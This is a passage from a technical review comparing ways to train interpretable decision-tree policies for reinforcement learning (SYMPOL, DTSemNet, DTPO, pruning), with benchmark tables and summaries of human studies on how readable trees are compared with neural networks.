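| Acrobot | −80 | −205 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −221 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | −10 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,343 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

SYMPOL beat the converted soft trees on every task, and its largest advantage over distillation was on Pendulum. All the trees failed on LunarLander, though SYMPOL did better than the others. Its average was more than 250 points below the score that counts as a solution, while the neural network landed reliably.

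SYMPOL's LunarLander score fell from −9 on validation episodes to −57 on test episodes, even though both used the same kind of tree, with no conversion in between. With only 25 test episodes, a difference of this size may be due to chance.

In the MiniGrid grid worlds, crisp tests suit the problem better because the features are categories such as "wall" or "lava". SYMPOL scored 0.953 on the larger lava map, compared with 0.799 for the better distilled tree and 0.760 for the network. On a map with random starting positions, it scored 0.964, compared with 0.845 for the better distilled tree. On the other three maps, SYMPOL and the distilled trees scored almost the same. SYMPOL also worked with advantage actor-critic, scoring 500 on CartPole. On Pendulum it scored −502, much worse than the network's −202.

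After pruning, SYMPOL's trees for the control tasks averaged 50.5 nodes, counting both tests and leaves. The distilled trees averaged 60.3 nodes at depth five and 291.6 at depth eight. One MountainCar tree mainly accelerates the car in the direction it is already moving, with a force that depends on the car's position. SYMPOL does not search for the smallest tree. Its CartPole trees averaged 39.4 nodes, while Vos and Verwer balanced the pole with seven, made up of three tests and four leaves. Marton and colleagues show a larger CartPole tree with 59 nodes, and many of its lower tests check the cart's position, which the policy does not need.

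### A policy that learned to follow the wall

Reading a SYMPOL tree revealed a mistake that did not show in its score. In the MiniGrid map DistShift, the agent has to reach the top right corner, and the lava and the goal never move. SYMPOL solved the map consistently, but its tree contained no test for the goal. The policy kept an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall. It avoided stepping into lava but had no rule for getting around it.

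Marton and colleagues then moved the lava and the goal, and the agent got stuck. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that earns full reward in training but differs from the one its designers intended. Retraining with random positions produced a tree that recognizes the goal and avoids lava and walls, and this tree solved the changed maps.

Other policies failed in the same way when the positions changed, so the tree's advantage was that people could see the problem in its rules before testing it. However, DistShift's designers built it to test for this kind of failure, and Marton and colleagues knew what to look for. The example doesn't show how often people would notice an unexpected flaw in a tree of 50 nodes.

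### Writing an oblique tree as a network

*Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and colleagues, 2024) introduces DTSemNet, a network that always picks the same leaf as the crisp oblique tree it represents. DTSemNet avoids the straight-through estimator when the actions are discrete.

The first layer calculates a value for every test, $z_i = w_i \cdot x - b_i$. A positive value means "go right" and a negative one "go left". The second layer applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, to both $z_i$ and $-z_i$. One result is the size of the value, and the other is zero. The last layer adds these results for each leaf, using fixed weights of 0 and 1. For a test that isn't on the path to the leaf, it adds both results. For a test on the path, it adds only the result for the direction that leads to the leaf. The leaf's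 score is therefore

$$L_\ell(x) = \sum_i |z_i| \; - \sum_{i \,\in\, F_\ell(x)} |z_i|,$$

where $F_\ell(x)$ contains the tests on the leaf's path that the state fails. Exactly one leaf has no failed tests, and it gets the highest score.

Suppose a tree of depth two has values of 0.5 at the root, −0.2 at the left child and −0.3 at the right child. Their absolute values add up to 1.0.

| Leaf | Failed tests | Score |
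|---|---|---|
| left, left | root | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| left, right | root and left child | 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| right, left | none | 1.0 |
| right, right | right child | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

The crisp tree goes right at the root and then left, to the leaf with the score of 1.0. Unlike the crisp tree's output, the scores change smoothly between boundaries. They measure how far the state was from reaching each of the other leaves, so gradient descent can use them to improve a test.

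Several leaves can stand for the same action, and the action's score is the highest score among them. In LunarLander, each subtree formed by the last two levels of the tree has one leaf for each of the four actions, so a tree with 32 leaves has eight such subtrees. The action at each leaf is fixed, and training adjusts only the 31 tests, which have 279 parameters in total.

The equivalence concerns the preferred action. PPO also needs action probabilities, which standard software computes by applying a softmax to the scores. If the two best actions in the example have scores of 1.0 and 0.7, the agent takes the first with a probability of 0.57 during training, while the finished tree always takes it. A neural network policy changes in the same way when it stops sampling. The finished tree keeps every branch and every feature used in its tests, which avoids the largest sources of conversion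 loss.

### Replacing the last straight-through step

Continuous actions need another step because the tree must use only the winning leaf's formula. Choosing that leaf is again a jump with no gradient. The 2024 version of DTSemNet used one straight-through estimator for this choice, whereas earlier methods used one at every test.

In 2026, Panda and colleagues found two faults in this arrangement. First, every leaf's output influences the update of the tests, including leaves far from the winning one. Second, training changes only the winning leaf's formula. If a test later sends the state to another leaf, that leaf's formula does badly because it has not been trained on such states, so the tree tends to go back to the old leaf. In one run on a set of medical scans, only eight of 32 leaves ended up with more than 180 examples each.

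The top-k method takes the k leaves with the highest scores and averages their outputs, weighted by a softmax. Only these leaves and the tests leading to them influence the update, which adjusts all k formulas. Training starts with k = 4 and reduces it to 1. At that point the tests no longer receive a gradient, so training adjusts only the formulas. On the scans, 20 leaves ended up with more than 180 examples, and the average prediction error over ten runs fell from 1.45 to 1.09.

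Panda and colleagues call the method approximation-free because the forward and backward passes use the same function for any given k. But with k = 4 that function blends four leaves, while the finished tree uses only one. Reducing k therefore converts the blend into the finished tree gradually, much like raising the steepness of a soft tree, with time for the formulas to adjust at the end. In reinforcement learning, the agent always acts with k = 1, while part of each update trains the blend. Soft actor-critic can work despite this difference because it already learns from experience that older versions of the policy collected.

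### Scores with exact gradients and oblique tests

Panda and colleagues compared DTSemNet with three other kinds of tree and with networks that had about as many parameters as the trees. The other trees were oblique trees trained with straight-through estimators (DGT, Karthikeyan et al., 2022), axis-aligned trees that use the method of Paleja and colleagues, and axis-aligned trees distilled from a network (VIPER). All trees had the same depth within each task. The scores are averages over five training runs, with 100 test episodes for each policy.

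| Task and depth | DTSemNet | DGT | Axis-aligned, straight-through | VIPER | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 4 | 500 | 500 | 496 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot, 4 | −82.5 | −83.1 | −88.6 | −83.9 | −84.0 |
| LunarLander, 5 | 252.5 | 183.6 | −85 | 86.7 | 245 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings, 6 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 10.5 |

The DTSemNet tree for LunarLander clearly solves the task with 32 leaves. According to Panda and colleagues, VIPER needs more than 1,300 leaves to reach a comparable score. The comparison favors DTSemNet in one respect, because each of its tests can use eight features while each of VIPER's uses one. A person therefore needs more arithmetic to follow each step of the DTSemNet tree.

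On LunarLander, the kind of test seems to matter more than the bias of the gradient, although the methods differ in other ways too. DGT and DTSemNet both use oblique tests, but DTSemNet has an exact gradient and scores 69 points higher. DGT, in turn, scores 269 points higher than the axis-aligned trees, which use straight-through estimators as it does. SYMPOL's score of −57 with axis-aligned tests fits this pattern.

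The order is different in FindAndDefeatZerglings, where DGT is last and DTSemNet is well ahead of the rest. This version of the StarCraft II game has 32 features and 30 actions, so its scores can't be compared with the 11.3 that Silva and colleagues reported for a soft rule list.

With continuous actions, the leaf formulas narrow the gaps. On LunarLander with adjustable engines, the top-k method averaged 282.5, the single straight-through estimator 277.2 and the network 276.1. DGT scored 131.9 with constant leaves and 267.9 with formulas, a much larger difference than that between the two versions of DTSemNet. On BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot must walk by controlling four joints, the top-k method scored 325.4, the straight-through version 315.0 and the network 315.3. The walker's tree has a depth of seven and up to 128 leaves, each with four formulas over 24 features. The formulas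 alone contain up to 12,800 numbers, so the policy is not readable even though its decisions are crisp.

### Refitting the tree to the policy gradient

Vos and Verwer's refitting method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), uses a standard tree algorithm to choose the tests, so it needs no gradient for them. The policy starts as a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.

Suppose the current tree pushes left or right with probability 0.5 in some CartPole state, and the agent pushed right with an advantage of 1. The derivative of the objective is then 0.5 for the logarithmic score of "push right" and −0.5 for "push left". With a learning rate of 1, the new scores differ by 1, and a softmax gives "push right" a target probability of 0.73. After computing targets for every state in the batch, DTPO fits a regression tree, which predicts numbers, to them. States that need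 similar changes tend to end up in the same leaf, and the leaf's probabilities are the average of their targets.

The leaves still hold probabilities during training, so the last step is to keep only the most probable action in each. To reduce the risk of this small conversion, Vos and Verwer test a version with fixed actions every ten rounds and return the best one they find. This means they choose the policy by the score of the final tree, which Marton and colleagues did not do when they tuned their soft trees.

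Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, limiting the trees to 16 leaves. DTPO had the higher average on seven tasks and VIPER on ten, although some of the differences are within the error of three training runs. VIPER's results depend on its teacher, a deep Q-network, while DTPO shares the strengths and weaknesses of policy-gradient methods such as PPO. In a three-dimensional navigation task, the teacher and the distilled tree both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49.3 and a PPO network 53.2. On the largest FrozenLake maze, where the only reward comes at the end, the teacher scored 0.64, VIPER 0.62, DTPO 0.15 and PPO 0.01.

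### What each method gives up

| Method | Tests | Leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous control trees | One feature | Linear formulas | Biased gradient, and formulas to interpret |
| SYMPOL | One feature | Action probabilities or constants | Biased gradient, and large batches late in training |
| DTSemNet | Weighted sums of all features | Fixed actions or linear formulas | Tests that are harder to read |
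| DTPO | One feature | Single actions | A new tree for every batch of at least 10,000 steps |

SYMPOL and DTPO produce the simplest rules, without losing performance on CartPole. On the harder LunarLander, no axis-aligned tree with discrete actions that learned directly from reward came close to landing reliably in these experiments, though Vos and Verwer did not test DTPO on it. This doesn't prove that such trees can't do it. With adjustable engines, the continuous control trees with constant leaves averaged 192.4, just below the 200 points that count as a solution, so the choice of actions and the training method also matter.

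Neural networks score higher than simple trees on several tasks. SYMPOL scores lower than networks on LunarLander and Pendulum. With at most 16 leaves, DTPO scored −628 on a version of Pendulum with two actions, while a PPO network scored −149. Under the same limit, DTPO scored 414 on the CartPole variant that starts with the pole hanging down, while a deep Q-network scored 599. The continuous control trees with two features per formula score lower than the best network on LunarLander and lane keeping, but nearly match it when they use all the features.

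DTSemNet matched or beat the networks on all six tasks, but those networks were small and no task had more than 32 features. Panda and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for images because a tree would need so many leaves that it would lose its advantages.

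## How readable the resulting trees are

A crisp tree can score as well as the soft tree it came from and still be hard to read. How hard depends partly on what the reader needs. An engineer investigating one odd engine burn has to trace a single decision. An inspector may want to predict what the agent would do in a state that has not come up yet, and whoever approves the policy may want to understand all of it.

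Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. For a tree, he points out, this can refer to either its total size or the number of steps in one prediction, and the size may grow much faster. A person may therefore be able to trace any single decision in a tree policy that is too large to understand as a whole.

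### The arithmetic in each kind of tree

The table counts the work needed to trace one decision in a full tree of depth four for LunarLander, which has eight features.

| Kind of tree | Tests to evaluate | Multiplications in the tests | Sigmoids | Leaves to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 15 | 120 | 15 | 16 |
| Crisp, oblique | 4 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Crisp, axis-aligned | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Few people would trace the soft tree without a computer. Using only the most probable leaf's action avoids averaging across leaves, but a reader still has to find that leaf. Marton and colleagues add that the leaves of a soft tree can't be read directly, because a leaf that strongly favours "push right" may contribute almost nothing to the action. They contrast the four-feature sum at the root of their soft CartPole tree with the root of a SYMPOL tree, which only checks whether the pole's angular velocity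 is at most −0.8.

Axis-aligned tests also make it easiest to predict how the action changes with the state. In the depth-two CartPole tree from the first section, a state with an angle of 0.03 and an angular velocity of −0.20 leads to a push to the left. The path shows that the action stays the same for any angle up to 0.05 and any angular velocity up to 0, regardless of the cart's position and velocity. With the oblique test "angle plus 0.25 times angular velocity is above 0", the limit on the angle depends on the angular velocity, and is 0.05 at −0.20 and 0.10 at −0.40. In a soft tree, a change in one feature can shift the weight of every leaf, so no short list of limits describes where the preferred action changes.

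How easily a reader can grasp the whole policy depends mostly on the size of the tree. Vos and Verwer can explain their four-leaf CartPole tree one path at a time. Their tree for the variant that starts with the pole hanging down has 29 nodes, even after they merged neighbouring leaves with the same action. They could still analyse it in parts because two of its subtrees roughly mirror each other, although nothing in the training required this symmetry. A common rule of thumb, which *RGMDT* (2024) repeats for trees extracted from trained agents, is that a tree is interpretable if its depth is below six, which means at most 32 leaves. This rule is a convention and doesn't distinguish between a test on one feature and a test on a sum of eight.

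### Fifteen people trace a CartPole policy

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people an online questionnaire with three CartPole policies: a crisp tree, a crisp rule list and a simplified neural network. The tree and the list came from their own training runs. For each policy, participants had to work out which action it would take in five given states. They then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was as a decision aid. The researchers also timed them.

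The kind of policy had a clear effect on the ratings (F(2,28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001 in an analysis of variance). In Tukey's follow-up test, participants rated both the tree (t = 6.02) and the rule list (t = 4.24) above the network, each with p < 0.0001. The times also differed (Friedman's Q(2) = 26, p < 0.0001). With 15 people and three policies, Q reaches its maximum of 30 only if everyone has the same order from fastest to slowest, so a value of 26 means that the order was much the same for most participants. In Dunn's follow-up test, participants took significantly less time with both the tree (z = −4.07) and the list (z = −5.23) than with the network.

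Silva and colleagues made the network much easier to calculate than a real one by removing its activation functions and reducing its weights to binary values, which leaves mostly additions. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The simplification makes the trees' advantage more convincing in one way, because the trees did better than even an easier version of the network. But the simplified network may not act like the trained one, so the participants did not compare two working policies.

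The study is also small and covers one task with four features. Silva and colleagues tested for differences in ratings and speed but not in the number of correct answers, so the faster readers may have been less careful. The study included no soft trees, so its results support crisp trees over networks but don't measure how much converting a soft tree to a crisp one improves readability.

### Thirty-four people trace a driving policy

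In their 2023 study of interpretable continuous control trees, Paleja and colleagues measured how accurately people could calculate a model's output. They gave 34 people, whose average age was 25, three models for controlling a car: a tree, the same kind of tree written as a paragraph of rules, and a neural network. The participants did the calculation for three inputs per model. Every output had two parts, acceleration and lane changing, so the highest score per model was six. The participants then used a 13-item questionnaire to rate how interpretable each model was.

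Participants calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001 for each measure). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any measure, so the advantage seems to come from the rules rather than the diagram.

Paleja and colleagues expected people to improve with practice, especially on the tree, but the first attempt was the fastest and most accurate. They suggest that participants got tired or that the first question was easier because it showed fewer cars. They also expected a picture of the traffic situation, included in half of the design, to make the models more interpretable, but it did not. Each person saw only one of the two driving tasks, either with or without the picture, so these comparisons rest on fewer people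 than the main result.

The trees in this study can have formulas in their leaves, so a reader who reaches a leaf may still have to do some arithmetic. Paleja and colleagues did not vary the number of features in the formulas or the depth of the tree, and they concede that it is unclear how these choices relate to interpretability. The trees can be small, though. On the task modelled on Interstate 94, a tree with four leaves and 49 parameters averaged a return of 911, compared with 901 for a network with 862 parameters, and neither made an unsafe lane change in ten test episodes.

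### Comparisons against weighted sums

The best evidence on how easily people can follow single-feature tests and weighted sums comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people online to run three small classifiers by hand, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. The classifiers were an axis-aligned tree, a logistic regression and a network with three hidden units. The logistic regression passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid, which is the same calculation as one node of a soft tree. Participants first calculated the yes-or-no answer for one input, then gave the answer after a small change to one feature.

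| Model | First input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns, and the network's 54% is not significantly better. The tree beat both other models on both questions, even though three of the four datasets were rotated, which presumably produced slanted boundaries that suit a weighted sum better. One tree had a path of ten tests for only two features.

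The comparison is somewhat unfair to oblique tests. A crisp oblique node needs only the weighted sum and a comparison, while the participants also had to calculate the sigmoid, though they could paste its formula into a search engine. But the largest sums had five terms, and participants calculated only one of them. A path through an oblique LunarLander tree of depth four has four sums of eight terms each.

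Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model on each input. Participants took longer when there were more operations. With trees, they also made more mistakes, but their accuracy showed no clear trend with the other two models.

### Features without names

Lipton's second kind of transparency, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, because a person may otherwise trace a decision correctly without learning anything about why the agent made it. The trees for Ms. Pac-Man in *ReShap* fail this requirement because they test 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. In one example, the agent takes action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A reader can easily check these comparisons, but they aren't expressed in terms of game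 objects such as ghosts or pellets.

The LunarLander tree in the same paper uses the simulator's features. One of its paths fires the main engine if the craft is descending and its angular velocity is low, a rule most readers can follow without help. However, the paper prints the tree only to depth three, while the reported scores come from the full tree, so a reader using the printed version could predict the wrong action.

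In a study in *ReShap*, 50 people inferred actions from a Ms. Pac-Man tree in four questions and rated their trust in it. The participants saw no other kind of model, so the study can't show whether a tree is easier to follow than the alternatives. The questions may not match the printed tree, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12 that run into the thousands, while the features in the printed example have values below 13.

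### Running time and program size as substitutes for readers

Reader studies are expensive, and each covers only a few models. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) replaces the readers with two measurements based on Lipton's distinction. It uses the time a program takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing a decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

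They first rewrite every policy as plain Python without loops or array operations, which they call unfolding. A linear policy for MountainCar, normally one call to a library, becomes three lines that each multiply the position and velocity by written-out weights, followed by comparisons to find the largest result. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements even when one had many times more parameters than another, because the software hid the differences.

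Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies from trained networks for classic control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games represented as lists of objects. They compared linear policies, axis-aligned and oblique trees with four to 128 nodes, and networks with two hidden layers of two to 16 units. On the classic control tasks, trees ran faster than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy balanced return and readability best on every task; a network did best on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. In Seaquest, where the state has 180 features, none of the distilled policies scored high enough to count as solving the game.

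They base their ranking of oblique trees on earlier user studies, in which people found axis-aligned trees easier to understand than models with equations. They draw no separate conclusion about oblique trees from their own measurements. Running time probably understates how much harder an oblique test is for a human reader, because a person takes far longer to multiply two decimals than to compare them, while a processor does both at about the same speed.

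Neither measurement accounts for what the variable names mean to a reader. Renaming "vertical speed" to "feature 4" would leave the running time unchanged and could make the program file smaller. Kohler and colleagues validate their method by reproducing the conclusions of earlier user studies, and Slack and colleagues' operation counts give it some direct support. But these results concern calculating an answer by hand, which is only the first of the three things a reader may want.

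### When a small network is shorter than a tree

Lipton objects to calling any type of model interpretable in itself, arguing that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, while a network with eight inputs, four hidden units and four outputs has 56 parameters. Kohler and colleagues' size measurements confirm that such cases occur among working policies.

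The objection is right about length, but someone can read all 56 numbers without understanding them. Tracing a decision takes ten comparisons in the tree and 48 multiplications in the network. The network in the study by Slack and colleagues had only three hidden units, and some participants still spent more than 30 minutes on it. They also did little better than chance when one input changed. A reader can study one branch of a large tree and ignore the rest, as Vos and Verwer did, whereas every hidden unit in a network can affect every action. A reader can therefore follow a single decision in a tree of almost any size, provided the features have names, but can understand the whole policy only when the tree is small.

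### How far a tree can shrink

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) tested how small distilled trees can get before the return drops. They copied trained networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves on ten tasks: CartPole, Acrobot, Pendulum, two versions each of MountainCar and LunarLander, and the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d. Most of the trees scored about as well as the networks they copied, but on HalfCheetah and Walker2d they reached only 56% and 46% of the network's return before any pruning.

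They compared three ways of pruning. The first limits the depth, and the second turns a node into a leaf once nearly all its recorded states have the same action. The third runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node and removes the least visited ones, provided that the return stays high enough. If $R_0$ is the return of the original tree and $R_{i-1}$ that of the last accepted one, the next tree must reach

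$$\min\big(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_0 - \Delta\big),$$

where Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step and Φ is a fixed floor. With an original return of 200, a Δ of 10 and a Φ of 160, the first pruned tree must score at least 190. If it scores 192, the next one may drop to 182, and no tree may score below 160.

On most tasks, the return fell slowly at first and then sharply beyond a certain size. The third method did best on most of them. For CartPole, it cut a tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. On LunarLander with adjustable engines, the return went down and came back up:

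| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |

The recovery is probably real, because the five reported trees with 116 to 126 leaves average 148 points and the five with 29 to 33 leaves average 187. The exact score of the 32-leaf tree is less certain. It is just above the 200 points that count as a solution, but the trees with 31 and 33 leaves score below 200, and the best of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck.

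Much of the reduction in size also comes from removing nodes that the task never needed. Ringer and Tokic note that the CartPole tree grows far larger than necessary if the limit allows it. Removing rarely visited nodes is risky, though, because a branch that handles emergencies is meant to be used rarely. The check on average return protects such a branch only if emergencies happen often enough in the test episodes. Ringer and Tokic did not test readability with people, and they concede that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one.

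### Few hard tests or many easy ones

Ding and colleagues favour oblique tests because they make a tree smaller. But Marton and colleagues think single-feature tests are better for readers, both individually and in the tree as a whole.

On LunarLander, Panda and colleagues report that VIPER's axis-aligned tree needs more than 1,300 leaves to match DTSemNet's 32-leaf oblique tree. Tracing one decision through the oblique tree takes five sums with 40 multiplications in total. The longest path through the axis-aligned tree has at least 11 comparisons, which most people would find easier. Neither policy is easy to grasp as a whole, because the oblique tree has 279 numbers in its tests and the axis-aligned tree has about 1,300 tests.

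The evidence from human readers favours axis-aligned tests for tracing and prediction. A very small oblique tree can give a better overview of the whole policy, as with the single test that schedules bridge repairs. None of the reader studies above showed people both kinds of tree for the same task, so it is unknown how much smaller an oblique tree must be to make up for its harder tests.

How easy a test is to read depends on whether its weighted sum means something, as well as on how many features it has. "Angle plus 0.25 times angular velocity" is the angle the pole would reach in a quarter of a second at its current speed, so a reader can understand the test as "the pole is about to lean right". Moayyedi and Yang make a similar point about bridges. Engineers already combine the conditions of a bridge's parts into a weighted health index and repair the bridge when the index crosses a threshold.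 An oblique test has the same form. A sum of height, tilt and leg contact in LunarLander has no such everyday meaning. Penalties that concentrate the weights on one or two features, like Qiqi Yang's, make a meaningful sum more likely, but a person still has to check whether the remaining features make sense together.
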